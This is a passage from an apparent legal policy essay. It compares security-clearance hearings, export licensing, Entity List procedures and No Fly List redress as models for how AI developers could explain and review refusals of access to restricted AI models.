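Binding government criteria could change this. In a 1926 Supreme Court case, the Board of Tax Appeals had refused a man permission to practise before it. The board had published eligibility rules but kept discretion to refuse people. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the rules gave the man an interest that due process protected, so the board had to give him notice, a hearing and a chance to answer. The Court decided the case on other grounds, and in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) it noted that it had never held that applicants for benefits, as opposed to people already receiving them, have an interest that due process protects. Still, if officials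 promised access to everyone who passed certain checks, a refused applicant could at least argue that she had passed them. Officials who want to avoid hearings therefore have a reason to keep their criteria vague.

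## How security clearances are decided and contested

Officials can avoid hearings by keeping their criteria vague, but the US government publishes its criteria for a security clearance, which is its finding that a person may see classified information. A defence contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can argue the case before an administrative judge. President Eisenhower created this right by executive order in February 1960, eight months after the Supreme Court ruled in *Greene v. McElroy* for an engineer who had lost his clearance.

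A linguist's recent case went through every stage. He was born in Iraq, became a US citizen in 2010, served in the Army and then worked for a contractor overseas. In September 2019 the military task force he was assigned to sent him back to the contractor, complaining that he had performed poorly, gone over his supervisor's head and made unwelcome advances towards a servicewoman. The contractor dismissed him. Dorsey (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-00278*, recounts that the linguist told a security interviewer in January 2020 that he had left because his contract ended. In October 2022 he wrote on another security questionnaire that the contractor had fired him after he reported discrimination. An investigator later confronted him with the contractor's record.

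### Thirteen guidelines and the whole person

Every federal agency that grants clearances must use the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The 13 guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behaviour, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
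- personal conduct, finances and criminal conduct
- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

Each guideline explains the concern, then lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and "mitigating conditions" that may answer them. Some examples:

| Guideline | May count against the applicant | May answer the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom a foreign government could put pressure on her | Contact so casual and rare that it creates little risk |
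| Finances | Unpaid debts | A medical emergency caused them and she acted responsibly |
| Criminal conduct | A credible allegation, even if nobody charged her | No reliable evidence that she committed the offence |
| Outside activities | Volunteering for a group that publishes on defence or protected technology | A security office finds no conflict with her duties |
| Information technology | Entering a computer system without authorisation | She did it by accident, reported it promptly and tried to put it right |

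Officials must then judge the whole person, using all the reliable information they have, good and bad. They weigh factors such as how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, why she did it and whether she has changed. Concerns under a single guideline can still be enough to refuse her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes the goal as deciding whether someone is "an acceptable security risk", which implies that the government will accept some risk. But officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

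Officials who have a specific worry about someone can approve them with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements.

The penetration tester with the mistaken fraud record would do well under these guidelines, because they list a lack of reliable evidence that the applicant committed the crime as a mitigating factor. The guidelines protect political opinion less clearly. They forbid discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and sexual orientation, but the list omits political views. Under the guideline on allegiance, "association or sympathy" with people who use illegal means to influence any government in the United States can count against an applicant. Read literally, that covers someone who sympathises with protesters who block a road outside a state capitol. Officials would probably overlook such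 sympathy, but the text leaves that to their discretion.

### Reasons, hearing and appeal

On 6 May 2024 the Defense Department sent the linguist a statement of reasons. The department's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) requires such statements to be as detailed as national security permits. The linguist's statement contained one allegation at first, and the government added eight more in September.

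An applicant has 20 days from receiving the statement to answer it under oath, and must admit or deny each allegation separately. If the applicant misses the deadline, the government can deny the clearance without taking any further steps. About 10% of recipients never answer, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs. An applicant who answers but doesn't want a hearing gets a copy of the government's evidence and 30 days to respond to it in writing.

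The linguist asked for a hearing at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) and to see various government documents. The judge ordered the government to hand over only those it intended to use against him, because the rules required no more.

At a hearing, both sides can question witnesses. A government lawyer must first prove any facts the applicant denies, but needs only "substantial evidence", which a DOHA decision quoted in Jones's *DOHA Hearings* defines as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". A judge can therefore accept an allegation without finding it more likely than not. The applicant then has to persuade the judge that granting the clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest.

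The judge may consider a classified record or an informant's statement that the applicant cannot examine. The applicant gets a summary, and the judge must take into account that he could not challenge the evidence. If the judge considers such evidence, only the Secretary of Defense or another department head can make the final decision to refuse a clearance, after personally reviewing the case. This requirement gives officials a reason to find evidence they can show the applicant. The Secretary can also skip the procedure when national security requires it, and may not delegate that power.

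The linguist's hearing took place on 29 July 2025, and Judge Benjamin Dorsey refused him a clearance on 16 October. Dorsey found against him on only two of the nine allegations, both about false accounts he gave in 2020 and 2022 of why he had left the contractor. The allegations decided in his favour included a far more serious one, that he had raped his wife in 2012, which he denied. The two findings were enough to refuse him because, under the guideline on personal conduct, lying to investigators is a ground for refusal in itself.

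Either side has 15 days from the judge's decision to file an appeal and 45 days to submit its written argument. The Appeal Board checks whether the evidence supports the findings, whether the judge followed the procedure and whether the conclusions were arbitrary or unlawful. It accepts no new evidence. The linguist argued that he had disclosed everything relevant as well as he could. The DOHA Appeal Board called his statement that his contract had ended "plainly false" and upheld the refusal on 14 January 2026 (*ISCR Case No. 24-00278*). He cannot reapply until a year after Dorsey's decision, and an employer will have to start the application.

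He had filled in the questionnaire more than three years earlier, and 20 months had passed since the statement of reasons. He spent much of that time waiting. For example, DOHA took nearly six months to assign the case to a judge after he answered the extra allegations.

### How often applicants lose

Jones reports that in fiscal 2021 the Defense Department's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances, or about one in 460. This rate combines denials with revocations of existing clearances, so it isn't the refusal rate for new applicants. It also leaves out people who never applied because they expected to fail.

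The few who reach an appeal do much worse. ClearanceJobs' *Majority of DOHA Appeals Still Result in Clearance Denial* (2021) reports that most are denied a clearance. Their cases were already doubtful, and the Appeal Board looks for errors rather than deciding cases afresh.

One clearance refusal from December 2025 resembles the decisions that AI vetters face. A 48-year-old systems administrator told an investigator that in a previous job he had changed colleagues' passwords about six times after they insulted him, so that they had to ask him to let them back in. Nobody had caught him. He had good performance reviews and warm references, but Borgstrom (2025) noted in *ISCR Case No. 24-02486* that the referees did not appear to know what he had done. The judge refused him a clearance under the information technology guideline alone.

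The refusal is reasonable, since the man had abused the kind of trust he was asking for. He also weakened his case by choosing to have it decided on paper, so the judge could not assess his credibility in person. But he lost because of something he had volunteered in an interview, and an applicant who reads the decision might conclude that saying nothing is safer. The linguist's case suggests the opposite. The guidelines need generous mitigating conditions partly so that applicants have good reason to risk being honest.

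Some applicants without a lawyer do mitigate the concerns against them. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02477*, Ross (2026) granted a clearance to an unrepresented applicant who had broken rules on handling protected information. A few weeks later, in *ISCR Case No. 25-00531*, Harvey (2026) accepted an applicant's answers on drugs and computer misuse but denied him a clearance over personal conduct.

### Weaker procedure for federal employees

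Government employees usually get fewer procedural protections than contractors who do the same job. According to *The Statement of Reasons*, a guide on a job site for people with clearances, Defense Department civilians and service members generally appeal to a personnel security appeal board in their own part of the department. A 1995 executive order guarantees them written reasons, a chance to reply, a personal appearance before someone other than the investigators, and an appeal to a panel. It does not give them the contractor's right to question witnesses, and nobody has to prove the disputed facts to a judge.

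Federal employees who are dismissed because they lost a clearance can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board reviews the dismissal, not the reasons for withdrawing the clearance, so an employee who thinks the investigators mistook her for someone else needs a different kind of hearing. In a case described by the Federal Circuit (2025), the Air Force removed a Texas employee in September 2020 because she was no longer eligible for a sensitive position. The board's judge considered questions such as whether her position was classified as sensitive.

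The extra stages also take time. The man in the Federal Circuit case *Thorogood v. Navy* (2026) lost before the Navy's appeal board in January 2024, before a Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) judge that October, and before the full MSPB in November 2025.

### What courts will review

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him because the job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the president has constitutional authority over secret information. It also reasoned that deciding whether to grant a clearance means predicting what a person might do with secrets, and that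 outsiders are badly placed to review that prediction.

*Webster v. Doe*, decided four months later, left courts a larger role. The CIA had dismissed a technician after he told the agency he was gay. A statute let the director dismiss any employee when he thought it advisable in the country's interests, so the Supreme Court refused to review whether he had used that power properly. But it allowed the technician to pursue his constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly barred courts from hearing them.

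Courts still reject most challenges to the motive for an individual clearance decision. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (Katsas, 2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled against an FBI employee who alleged discrimination and retaliation after he lost his clearance for failing three polygraph tests. To decide whether the failed tests were a pretext, judges would have had to assess how much of a risk he was, which *Egan* leaves to the FBI. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that another appeals court also relied on *Egan* in April 2026, when it rejected a man's claim that officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination.

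Judges are more willing to enforce a procedure than to review the decision itself. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* describes a divided July 2026 ruling on intelligence officers whom the government had fired over assignments on diversity and accessibility. The court upheld an order requiring their agencies to let them appeal internally, and it did not have to decide whether they should keep their jobs. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

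### Clearances withdrawn from lawyers in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump bypassed the ordinary procedure and ordered every agency head to revoke any active clearances held by certain named people. ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) quotes the order, which included Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris, Liz Cheney and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers from the intelligence agencies.

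Trump also issued separate orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, largely because of clients they had represented. According to The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, the orders suspended the clearances of everyone at the firms until officials had reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest. The orders also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms.

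Four judges in Washington ruled for the firms between May and June 2025. In Susman Godfrey's case, Judge Loren AliKhan found retaliation that violated the First Amendment, according to The Texas Lawbook.

Zaid sued in May 2025, and on 23 December Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to reinstate his clearance. The opinion, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), begins with the rule that officials may not retaliate against people for their speech. Ali reasoned that representing whistleblowers is protected activity and that losing a clearance is a serious enough penalty to count as retaliation. According to Law & Crime, which quotes the opinion, his evidence of motive included Trump calling Zaid a "sleazeball" and saying someone should sue him for treason.

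Ali could rule for Zaid despite *Egan* and *Lee* because the government had revoked the clearance summarily. If an agency had assessed Zaid as a risk, Ali would have had to decide whether to question that assessment. This distinction protects people from open retaliation, but it gives less protection to someone whose agency first documents ordinary-looking reasons for revoking a clearance. According to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*, the government obeyed the order while it appealed, and left open the possibility that agencies would try to revoke the clearance again for new reasons.

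On 2 March 2026 the administration told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals in the law firm cases, and the next day it changed its mind. The court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The same court heard the law firm cases and Zaid's on 14 May. A government lawyer argued that judges may not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the argument covered revocations based on the holder's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

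The argument has a serious basis, because if the president decides who sees the nation's secrets, a judge who restores a clearance is forcing him to share them. Paul Clement, representing the firms, replied that Trump had skipped the executive branch's usual 13-step analysis and had tried to hurt the firms everywhere he could, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

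### What restricted models could borrow

AI vetters could copy the form of the clearance guidelines without copying their content. The guidelines on alcohol and sexual behaviour are meant to identify poor judgment and secrets that a foreign spy could use for blackmail. Those concerns matter less when a developer can watch what a customer does with its model. Copying the clause on "sympathy" would be a mistake. But publishing the disqualifying facts, along with what can mitigate them, gives applicants specific concerns to address instead of a general worry. OpenAI's "risk considerations" do not do this, and neither did the five reasons for refusal that Anthropic listed in October.

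Mitigating conditions would help applicants whose records are accurate but misleading. Suppose a security engineer broke into her school's network at 17, admitted it and has worked honestly for the 15 years since. Neither company says in its published criteria how it would weigh those 15 years. Conditional approval should also work better for AI models than for classified information. A person who has read a classified document can repeat it years later without anyone noticing, but an AI developer can limit an engineer to using the model on her employer's systems and check her use every week.

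Written reasons would help the penetration tester most. A statement of reasons would name the court and date of the conviction, which was a man's. She would deny that it was hers, and the vetter would have to produce evidence that it was. The clearance system also addresses the worry about helping criminals, because officials can withhold details that would harm national security but must disclose the rest.

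Clearance cases also separate the people who investigate from the people who judge. The separation is incomplete, since the Defense Department's general counsel appoints both the lawyers who argue against applicants and the judges who hear the cases. Even so, one of the department's judges rejected seven of its nine allegations against the linguist. An AI company could get some of the same benefit by giving a disputed refusal to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision.

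The delays would be much more damaging for AI. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within a year, so an applicant who waited 20 months for a final answer, as the linguist did, might win access to a model that was already obsolete. Even the systems administrator, who had no hearing, waited about eight months from his statement of reasons to his refusal, partly because a government shutdown sent every DOHA judge home for six weeks. A vetter with enough reviewers could take the tester's dispute through the same steps in days.

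Cost is another obstacle. Clearance applicants pay for their own lawyers, and the government does not refund the fees even if they win. It reimburses lost earnings only if the applicant proves that the government's gross negligence caused the loss. A contractor's employee may accept these costs to save a career, but a small testing firm is unlikely to spend $20,000 (an invented figure) on a dispute over its subscription to an AI model.

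The rule that doubt favours national security also has a weaker basis outside the clearance system. In a clearance decision, the government is deciding whether to share its own secrets, and *Egan* rests on the president's authority over them. A restricted model belongs to a private company that may want to sell access to it. Officials can still argue that courts should defer to their predictions about cyberattacks, but they would need more than *Egan* to justify blocking the sale without review.

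Finally, a clearance applicant has a sponsor. The employer starts the application and usually needs the person cleared to do a job, so it has a reason to keep the post open and push for a decision. The system depends heavily on that need, and a case normally stops if the applicant no longer needs access. The self-employed tester can apply for a restricted model without anyone's backing. That helps her apply, but if something goes wrong, nobody else has much reason to fight for her, and the developer loses only one small customer if she gives up.

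## How export licensing handles refusals

An export licence is government permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The seller normally applies for it and would lose a sale if the government refused, so the buyer usually has a company arguing on its behalf. The drawback is that the buyer depends on the seller to keep pursuing the application.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports. Suppose its rules clearly covered a restricted model, and an American developer wanted to send a copy to a testing firm in Nairobi.

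### Ninety days

BIS would look at the model, what the firm planned to do with it, any intelligence about the firm, and how reliable each party seemed. *Part 750* gives BIS nine days after registering an application to approve it, announce that it intends to refuse, ask for missing information or send the file to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can all review applications.

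Each department then has 30 days to make a recommendation. If it wants BIS to refuse, it must give reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees:

| Stage | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS makes its first check | 9 |
| Other departments make recommendations | 30 |
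| The chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 |
| A department that disagrees may escalate | 5 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 |
| A department that disagrees may escalate | 5 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 |
| A department that disagrees may appeal to the president | 5 |

The stages add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president. Each time a department escalates a case, a more senior official must sign. A Senate-confirmed appointee can take a case to the Advisory Committee, but only the head of the department can take it to the Review Board. This probably discourages weak objections, since few officials want to take up a cabinet secretary's time with one.

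A case can take much longer than 90 calendar days because BIS doesn't count time spent waiting for the developer to answer questions, for American officials to check the buyer abroad, or for a foreign government to consider whether to give assurances. The president has no deadline. The developer may speak at an open session of the Operating Committee, but only a department can escalate the case.

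### A chance to answer before the refusal

Suppose BIS decides to refuse because the Nairobi firm's director has the same name as an arms dealer. BIS must notify the developer in writing within five days. In the notice, it must give the legal basis, the specific considerations behind the decision (as far as national security and foreign policy allow), and any changes that would make it reconsider. It must also name an official who can discuss the case.

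The developer has 20 days to respond before the refusal takes effect, so it could clear up the mistake by sending the director's passport. BIS doesn't have to reply, and the refusal becomes final unless BIS tells the developer by the 45th day after the notice that it has changed its mind. BIS's silence therefore doesn't help the applicant the way another department's does.

The developer then has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. According to BIS's *Part 756*, the Under Secretary can grant or refuse an informal hearing, but must decide the appeal within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. That decision is final. The refusal stays in effect during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

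The export licensing process gives applicants less protection than the hearing a defence contractor's employee gets over a security clearance, because there is no administrative judge and no right to question witnesses. But applicants can respond before a refusal takes effect, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises. After granting a licence, however, BIS can revoke it without notice.

### Lists and votes

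BIS can also restrict a buyer before anyone applies for a licence. According to BIS, the Entity List names parties that officials reasonably believe are involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters need a licence to send a listed party the items specified in its entry.

A committee of representatives of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. If four departments vote, three can put the Nairobi firm on the list, and any one can block its removal. The other departments can overcome that block by escalating the case, because the higher committees decide by majority.

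The firm has no chance to respond before the committee adds it to the list. It can request removal afterwards, and the committee should vote within 30 days, but the firm cannot appeal to the Under Secretary if it loses. Moloney (2025), in a student comment for the *Administrative Law Review*, urged officials to cite the specific statutory provisions behind their security concerns and to set a more realistic timetable for removals.

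BIS also keeps a list of trusted buyers, called "validated end-users", who can receive approved items without the exporter applying for a licence each time. *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to add a company to this list but only a majority to remove one, the reverse of the rule for the list of restricted companies. Both lists make it easier to restrict a company than to help it, which is reasonable when one bad export can do great harm. But requiring unanimity also lets a single department with a grudge or outdated information keep a harmless company out.

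The validated list is export law's closest equivalent to a list of trusted partners for an AI model. Companies can apply to join it, the committee has 30 days to decide on a complete application, and Commerce tells them the result. If the government nominates a company, it must notify the company before the vote. Commerce Secretary Lutnick published no such procedure for his list of organisations that could use Mythos 5.

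### A letter to one company

BIS can act fastest by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The government doesn't publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that letters about chips have usually concerned specific buyers, and that public rules have often followed.

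A private letter to the exporter is useful when a shipment is about to leave and officials have just learned who will receive it. Publishing a rule would take too long and might reveal to the buyer how the government found out. But other companies don't learn about the new restriction, and the buyer may never learn why its order wasn't filled.

The committee behind the Entity List can decide to send such a letter, but BIS can also send one without the committee. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that these letters don't necessarily go through the same departmental review as licences, S&P Global (2026) reported. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the congressional committee questioning Kessler, complained that officials increasingly make major policy in private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

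### Why courts have little to review

Someone who loses a dispute with a federal agency can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court can set aside the agency's decision if it is arbitrary or contrary to law. The Act also usually requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted most of the Commerce Department's export control work from these requirements, including the provisions on judicial review.

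A company can still argue that officials did something Congress plainly gave them no power to do, but such claims rarely succeed. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, made this argument after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. The D.C. Circuit (2022) upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction because a company must show that officials clearly broke a specific limit on their power, not just that they probably misread the statute.

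Companies on some other security lists have more legal grounds for a challenge. The Chinese sensor maker Hesai sued under both the Administrative Procedure Act and the due process clause after the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. It lost in the trial court, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the judgment in August 2026 in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026).

Courts can still hear constitutional claims, as they did in *Webster v. Doe*, because the export exemption doesn't clearly bar them. A company with an existing contract could therefore bring a due process claim, as Ralls did over its wind farms. Courts may review classified evidence without showing it to the company.

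### Bernstein and the licensing of code

The best-known free speech challenge to export licensing came from Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed permission, and officials told him the program was a munition and required a licence. The government later moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, but Bernstein still needed a licence.

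In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring him to get a licence before publishing was therefore a prior restraint, which the government may impose only with strong procedural safeguards. The court took these safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, courts must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must go to court to justify a ban.

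The encryption rules failed this test because officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security, no deadline applied once a case reached the president or went to an internal appeal, and courts could not review the result. Ordinary export licensing still has all three features.

The ruling is not binding, however. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before that happened. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful.

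*Bernstein* would help a developer that wants to publish a model more than an applicant who wants to use one. Even the developer would have trouble, because the judges limited their ruling to source code and nobody can read a model's weights as an explanation of anything. The Nairobi firm could not make the argument, because it is a foreign organisation abroad. An American applicant would have a stronger argument for access to a general model that drafts text than for access to a tool that finds flaws.

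### A foreign engineer at an American laboratory

Export rules can apply when nothing leaves the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that they cover the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a deemed export. For example, if a technology needs a licence for Brazil and someone at an American laboratory gives the controlled design files to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil.

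The laboratory has to work out whether she will receive the technology or only be near it. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily a release. So she can probably walk past the equipment, but she can't study the design without a licence. The laboratory can apply for one and give her other work while it waits.

The laboratory checks the rules for the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so if she later became a Portuguese citizen, it would check the rules for Portugal. If she got a green card, refugee status or asylum in the United States, she would no longer count as a foreign person.

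Some employers try to avoid export licensing by hiring only citizens, which federal law (8 U.S.C. 1324b) generally forbids. An employer with at least four workers may not reject or dismiss citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules alone usually don't require it, since they let these groups see the technology without a licence.

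Employers have misapplied export rules even when trying to comply. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it combined its export check with its check on the right to work, and required permanent residents to show a foreign passport. The same year the department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly cited export rules as grounds for not hiring refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX denied discriminating, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

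The Brazilian engineer has less protection, because the rule on citizenship status doesn't cover temporary visa holders. The laboratory may decide that applying for a licence for her is too much trouble. But it may not reject her because of her national origin, and it would risk breaking that rule if it applied for licences for British engineers and never for Brazilians.

Section 1324b covers hiring and firing but not access to tools at work. An accountancy firm might not violate it by keeping a refugee on staff but denying her access to a restricted model because it mistakenly feared breaking export law. Firms are likely to be this cautious if models become controlled. Mondaq's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* warns that a customer could commit a deemed export when foreign staff use an internal tool that passes their requests to a controlled model, even if they never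 log in to the model.

### The June directive

The directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an "is informed" letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an export poses an unacceptable risk of reaching certain military intelligence users.

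The second power doesn't fit a worldwide ban well. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* concerns the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person anywhere, whether or not they had any link to military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the breadth of the requirement unprecedented.

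More fundamentally, it is unclear whether the nurse received an export at all. The model ran on a server and sent her an answer, while its weights stayed on the server. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

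One of the government's two serious replies is that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, so access may eventually reveal some of what the weights contain. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs.

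The other reply is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they explain how to build a cyberweapon. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks this is arguable. But it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

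The directive was therefore easiest to defend where it kept weights from Anthropic's foreign employees and hardest where it cut off ordinary users abroad. But Rozenshtein points out that even restricting those employees might have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

### What Anthropic could have done

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company got no notice of intent to deny because it had never applied for anything.

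It could have applied for a licence afterwards, but BIS presumes it will refuse licences required under section 744.22. The normal timetable also allows 39 days just for the first check and the departments' recommendations, whereas the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

Companies could apparently also appeal to the Under Secretary, since these letters are not on the list of actions that cannot be appealed. But Kessler would have had to overrule Lutnick, his own superior, and he soon defended the letter before Congress. He told the House committee that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the June executive order.

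Anthropic could have argued in court that Commerce had exceeded its powers, or that due process entitled Anthropic to see the unclassified evidence. The first claim would have been stronger than most such claims, because Commerce was contradicting its own published advice. But a judge might still have hesitated to restore access during an alleged emergency. Anthropic negotiated instead, which was probably its fastest option.

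### Why the users had no procedure of their own

The letter was addressed to Anthropic, so Anthropic's customers received neither a decision nor reasons. A user in Toronto could have tried to appeal under Part 756, which is open to anyone "directly and adversely" affected by a BIS action. But BIS could have replied that its action restricted Anthropic and affected the user only indirectly. An American user had an even weaker case, because the directive didn't cover Americans.

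One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the directive. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it. On 23 June it asked a federal court to cancel the directive and to suspend it in the meantime (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Some of its claims relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, so the export exemption was an obvious obstacle to those claims. Its argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute didn't depend on that act. A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion no longer urgently needed an injunction.

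### What the licensing model would add

Officials who review AI customers could adopt much of the ordinary licence procedure. If a department had to object within 30 days, cite a law and give reasons, it couldn't keep an applicant waiting indefinitely by saying nothing. An official who disliked the advocacy group's campaign would have to find a legal ground for refusing the group and persuade other departments to agree, or at least not to escalate. This would give applicants some protection against one official's prejudice, but little if every department acted on the same hint from the White House. "Foreign policy interests" is also a broad enough ground to hide a political motive.

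The notice of intent to deny would let an applicant correct a mistaken record and see whether a smaller request might succeed. The Nairobi firm might get the model if it agreed to use the developer's servers and test only systems that its clients own.

But these protections belong to the exporter. If BIS confuses the firm's director with an arms dealer, it sends the notice to the developer, which may decide that replying isn't worth the trouble for one small customer. The firm could then lose access over an error it could have corrected with a passport, without learning that the developer had 20 days to reply.

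The penetration tester with the mistaken fraud record would not get even that, because as an American in the United States she needs no export licence. If officials privately asked a developer to leave her off its list, there would be no application for the departments to vote on, no deadline for their decision and no notice for anyone to answer.

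## How a refusal could be explained and challenged

To get a mistake put right, a refused applicant must first learn that she was refused, and why. She then needs a chance to correct the facts, a reviewer who did not make the first decision, and a remedy that comes while it is still useful. If the vetter also publishes figures on appeals, outsiders can see how often its reviewers find mistakes. Each of these steps already exists somewhere, though governments and companies have mostly introduced them under pressure from courts or legislators.

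### Notice and reasons

The US government's No Fly List bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the United States. Officials may list anyone they reasonably suspect of posing certain terrorist threats. Travellers turned away by an airline could complain to a redress programme at the Department of Homeland Security. The department reviewed each case, but until 2015 its reply neither confirmed nor denied that the traveller was on the list.

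Thirteen travellers joined a lawsuit over this, *Latif v. Holder*. Judge Anna Brown ruled in her *Opinion and Order* (2014) that the process was unconstitutional. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, well short of showing that a suspicion is probably true. Travellers had to guess what evidence might rebut the suspicion, and suing afterwards helped little because the judge would review the same one-sided file.

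The government argued that it updated the database daily and audited it regularly. Brown pointed to Rahinah Ibrahim, who was on the list in 2004 only because of human error. Officials soon took her off, but nobody discovered the error until 2013. She kept having trouble travelling until 2014, when a judge ordered the government to purge the mistaken entry from all its databases.

Vague notice also wastes the vetter's time. In 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an American charity, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. More than a year later it gave the charity 35 documents and a three-page summary of its secret evidence. KindHearts had to guess what the Treasury might be worried about, and it replied with 1,369 pages of evidence, which the Treasury misplaced. The judge held that notice must come from the government because "it alone knows what it believes". Likewise,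 when an AI developer refuses a testing firm access to a model, only the developer knows its reasons.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some private companies to explain their decisions to users. A hosting service, meaning a company that stores what its users post, must give a user a statement of reasons if it removes her post or suspends her account over what she posted. The statement must include the facts, the specific law or contract term the company relied on, whether it used software, and how she can challenge the decision.

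The EU's Digital Services Act probably doesn't help someone who is refused access to a restricted model. A company must give reasons when it restricts its service because of content a user has supplied, and a new applicant hasn't posted any. An approved user whom a developer suspends over uploaded files has a stronger claim to reasons, if the developer's service counts as hosting. But the Act's rules on complaints and outside dispute settlement cover only online platforms, which spread users' posts to the public, and a model that answers one tester in private doesn't do that. A developer could still choose to provide a similar statement of reasons, since companies already produce them in enormous numbers.

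### Evidence the applicant cannot see

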